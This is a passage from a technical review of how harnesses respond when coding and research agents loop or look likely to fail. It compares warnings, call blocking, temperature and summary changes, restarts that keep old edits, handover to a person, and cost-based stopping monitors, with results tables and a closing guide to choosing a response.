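| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |

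The critic did only 2 points better than random interventions at the same rate, so most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself rather than poor timing. Small differences are unreliable, though, since the critic with a threshold of 0.6 scored 54.7% in the main experiment and 51.0% here.

Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this approach when *d* is greater than *r*, although it requires a reliable way to recognise the better result.

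These experiments used a general prediction of failure, not evidence of a loop. An interruption probably does less harm to a run that has already failed in the same way five times. A designer can check this with a pilot that measures *r* and *d* for the loop alarm itself.

### Warning the agent

A warning takes few tokens to add, but its effect depends on the agent. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 monitors a coding agent and writes feedback on its mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feedback disrupted reasoning that was already sound.

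More specific feedback can make an agent perform worse. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written for each run, MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen-3-8B's rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no warnings.

### Why small models repeat a forbidden or deleted call

Very small models can become more likely to make a call after seeing it fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, measuring how likely each was to write a particular failing call before trying it, and again after the history contained the call and its error. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

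To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it, and little came from the content of the message.

Telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not measurably change the probability of a repeat, because the instruction leaves the text of the call in the context. Deleting the call removes that text but also restores the exact context in which the model chose it. If the model always picks its most likely next token, it will make the same choice again. Random sampling would make this less certain.

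Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated tasks. The first column below shows the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed one.

| What the harness does after a failure | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
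| Deletes the failed call | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but prevents the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Combines the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The ban prevents the model from generating the exact string of a failed call. It reduced repetition but didn't increase success, partly because the model often wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a call. With the instruction, the model solved more tasks, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify, but the effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment covered only 24 tasks and one model, and its most reliable result is the large increase in repeats after deletion.

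The context should change after a failure, but not by adding another copy of the failed call. Error messages that quoted the call roughly doubled the odds of a repeat. A loop warning for a small model should probably describe the repeated action instead of quoting it.

Larger models may not need this precaution. Qwen3-8B rarely repeated its latest call immediately when that call was still in its history.

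### Blocking the call

Blocking a repeated call prevents the tool from running again, but the model may still propose the call. In *DeLoop*, a blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. In the main comparison, a blocker for exact duplicates left the success rate almost unchanged at 25.3%, compared with 25.1% without it. Having the agent reflect when it got stuck gave a success rate of 24.3%.

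Blocking a repeated call is useful mainly when the call is expensive or has side effects, such as sending an email. Training changed the model's choices much more than blocking did. After training on its own loops, Qwen3-8B proposed a repeated call in only 13.6% of tasks. But training requires access to the model's weights, so a harness cannot do it in response to an alarm.

### Changing the sampling or the context

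If an agent gets stuck because it has become too certain of its next action, a harness can make its choices more random or change what it reads. Duan and colleagues compared both approaches in terminal agents, where token entropy falls before a loop. They tested adaptive temperature, which adjusts how randomly the model samples, and a method that replaces the history with a summary. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

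| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops, but summaries better preserved accuracy in strong models. More than half of the looping remained with either method.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a higher temperature reduced loops in reasoning text without correcting the learning errors behind them, which is a reason not to rely on temperature alone. When the model gave too little probability to a step that would make progress, its answers were still longer than necessary. A higher temperature can also cause new mistakes, as it seems to have done for Model E in the government exercise.

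Summarising an agent's history can cause loops as well as break them. In *DeLoop*, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one repeated call and result rose from 29.0% with the full history to 57.3% when the harness summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. The rate was still between 52.0% and 62.7% when the summaries listed the calls the agent had already tried. *DeLoop* summarises routinely, whereas Duan and colleagues used summaries as a remedy for looping, so the results don't directly conflict. But they show that a summary can leave out something the agent needs or fail to stop it from repeating a listed call. Developers should measure the effect on their own harness's runs before treating summaries as a safe response.

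Another way to change the context is to shorten old tool results. *Same Model, Different Harness* tested this in a coding harness called Yuj, as part of a package with three components:

- Yuj shortens older tool results as the context window fills, but keeps the newest four in full.
- A detector looks for patterns such as repeated failing commands or repeated reading without an edit. When it finds one, Yuj tells the agent to change its approach.
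- Safeguards correct or block a few predictable command problems.

With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the package raised the number of tasks Qwen3.6 solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the stall detector may have contributed little to this gain, because with a window of 262,144 tokens, the same model solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. If warnings about stalled work had caused most of the gain, some of it should have remained with the larger window.

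The comparison harness also ended a run when its history filled the window, whereas Yuj could keep going by shortening old results. In the small window, runs with the package took about twice as many turns in total, so more room to work is the likelier explanation, although loops may also be more common in a small window. The paper proposes settling this by switching only the detector's response on and off while keeping the other two components fixed.

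### Reflecting during a run or restarting after it

*Last Step Matters* compared two ways of using stated confidence in web research. The reflection method of Zhang and colleagues makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 0.8. BrowseConf-Neg checks confidence only in the final answer. If that confidence is below 0.9, the agent starts again from scratch and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten runs.

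Restarting gave higher accuracy than reflecting for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks tested. Accuracy also kept rising with each extra run. This fits the earlier finding that confidence predicts failure well only at the end of a research run.

This comparison does not show that restarting is better than reflection for a stuck agent. BrowseConf-Neg acts only after a run has finished, so it saves none of the steps wasted in a loop. It also gives the new run an answer to avoid, which reflection does not provide. Restarting is simple in web research because searches leave nothing to clean up, whereas a coding agent may have changed files. *Last Step Matters* did not compare the two methods on coding tasks.

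Undoing recent steps is a middle option between reflecting and restarting. The harness must be able to restore an earlier state, which is easy for files under version control but impossible for an email the agent has sent. It also requires choosing a good step to return to. Undoing the latest edit would not help the stuck invoice agent, because its mistake was assuming that the test used the file it was editing.

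### Restarting with the old edits

A cold restart discards everything, including work that might have been useful. Wang and colleagues built a restart that keeps the agent's code changes but not its reasoning. A small monitor reads the task and the last eight steps and predicts whether a coding run will fail. After an alarm, the harness does the following:

1. It lets the agent finish its current edits and stops it after five steps without another change.
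2. It saves the changes as a patch.
3. It starts a new run of the same model with an empty history.
4. It offers the patch to the new agent as an unverified lead, which the agent can inspect, apply or remove. The patch is off at the start.

The new agent received no written summary of the old run because long summaries had led new agents to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts. The monitor's threshold was set to interrupt 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. With the same alarms, a cold restart raised success to 66.8%, and a restart with the old edits raised it to 71.8%.

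The break-even rule explains the difference. The published rates imply that the monitor interrupted 194 of 500 runs. Of those 194, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded, so the precision was 59%.

| Restart | Failing runs rescued (of 114) | Successful runs spoiled (of 80) | Break-even precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 23 (20%) | 22 (28%) | 58% | 1 run |
| With the old edits | 33 (29%) | 7 (9%) | 23% | 26 runs |

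The cold restart barely passed its break-even point. Keeping the edits rescued more failures and, more importantly, did much less harm after a false alarm, because the new agent could continue from a nearly correct patch. When the harness cut the run off immediately instead of waiting for edits to settle, the share of false alarms that ended in failure rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

These restarts had a fresh budget, which partly explains why a cold restart did no harm here, whereas continuing beat restarting when both shared one token cap. Even after subtracting the tokens saved by stopping early, restarts with edits used 43.8% more tokens than ordinary single runs, and cold restarts used 18.2% more, so some of the difference in success may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the method helps with loops specifically. The stuck invoice agent's edits would be useless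 to a new agent, but a new agent without the old history might question which copy of the program the test imports.

### Handing the task to a person

A person can supply what the agent lacks, such as a password, a decision or a new idea, but only if the handover explains the problem. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, describes a second agent that monitors the first and hands its task to a person when any of three triggers fires:

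- The agent calls the same tool with the same arguments more than a set number of times, such as three.
- The task needs nuanced judgment or involves a high-stakes decision.
- The task or a single tool call takes unusually long.

The person receives the original request, the full conversation, any partial results and the current state of the task, along with a summary of what the agent was trying to do, why it could not continue and which trigger fired. For the stuck invoice run, the person might learn from the summary that five edits to invoice.py had left the test result at 100.00 and that the agent had not checked which file the test imports. Someone who knows the project could probably solve that in a minute, but reading the full log might take much longer.

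The experiment doesn't show that handovers work. The agent succeeded in 75.8% of 512 runs without the monitor and 83.6% of 517 runs with it, a difference of about 40 successful runs. But only three runs led to a handover, and one of those succeeded, so something else must explain nearly all of the gain. The average run without the monitor lasted about 10 microseconds, far too short for a call to a language model, which suggests that the agent was simulated. The design is a sensible template, but it needs to be tested with real agents and people.

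### Stopping the run

Stopping a failing run saves the rest of its cost. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when this lowers the cost per solved task. Let *g* be the share of the agents' total cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *f* the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops. Relative to letting every run finish, the cost per solved task is

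(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *f*)

This is below 1 when the savings (*g*) exceed the monitoring overhead (*m*) plus the share of successes lost (*f*).

A monitor that predicts well can still raise the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5, monitoring runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75. It avoided 16.0% of the agents' cost, but its own checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task was therefore 1.289 / 0.957 = 1.35 times the cost without a monitor.

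Liang and colleagues instead trained small models on finished runs and averaged the predictions of five. Their monitor, also called StopLoss, reads the last three actions and results at step 5 and every third step after that. They set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful calibration runs.

| Benchmark and agent | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
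|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one benchmark and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, even though the AUROC was nearly the same on both. This may be partly because successful runs on SWE-bench Pro were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

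Stopping an agent after an alarm can lower the cost per solved task but still be a serious loss for anyone who needs particular bugs fixed. On SWE-bench Pro, stopping reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 144 to 104.

Correct stops can still save a lot, because failing runs would often have continued for a long time. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna's correctly stopped runs had a median of 64.5% of their cost remaining. But there were only eight such runs, and three of them accounted for about two-thirds of the savings.

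### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the repeated action is for. In the stuck invoice run, the harness could log the second identical test failure and send a message after the third: "Your edits have not changed the result. Check that the test uses this file." Blocking the test command would be a mistake, because the agent needs it to check its next idea. If two more attempts failed the same way, the harness could restart the task or ask a person. It should end the run only if neither option is available or worthwhile.

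The table applies this reasoning to each response. The evidence it lists is a starting point for a pilot, not a set of tested thresholds.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | One repeated call, result or idea | Almost none, though many false entries can hide real ones |
| Warn the agent | Several similar attempts with the same failure | The agent may abandon a sound approach, and strong agents may suffer most |
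| Block the call | An identical call and result, with no relevant change in between | The agent cannot poll a job or rerun a test that it needs |
| Change the sampling or context | Repetition that continues after a warning | More random choices cause errors, or a summary omits something important |
| Undo recent steps | A known good state and a reliable way to restore it | The agent loses correct work and may not find it again |
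| Restart the task | Low confidence in a finished answer, or a confirmed loop with enough budget left | A run that would have succeeded may fail, though keeping its edits reduces the risk |
| Hand it to a person | A loop that cheaper responses did not break, or a need for information or permission | The person loses time and may start to ignore alarms |
| Stop the run | A confirmed loop with no affordable alternative, or a monitor calibrated on the same kind of task | A task that the agent would have solved remains unsolved |
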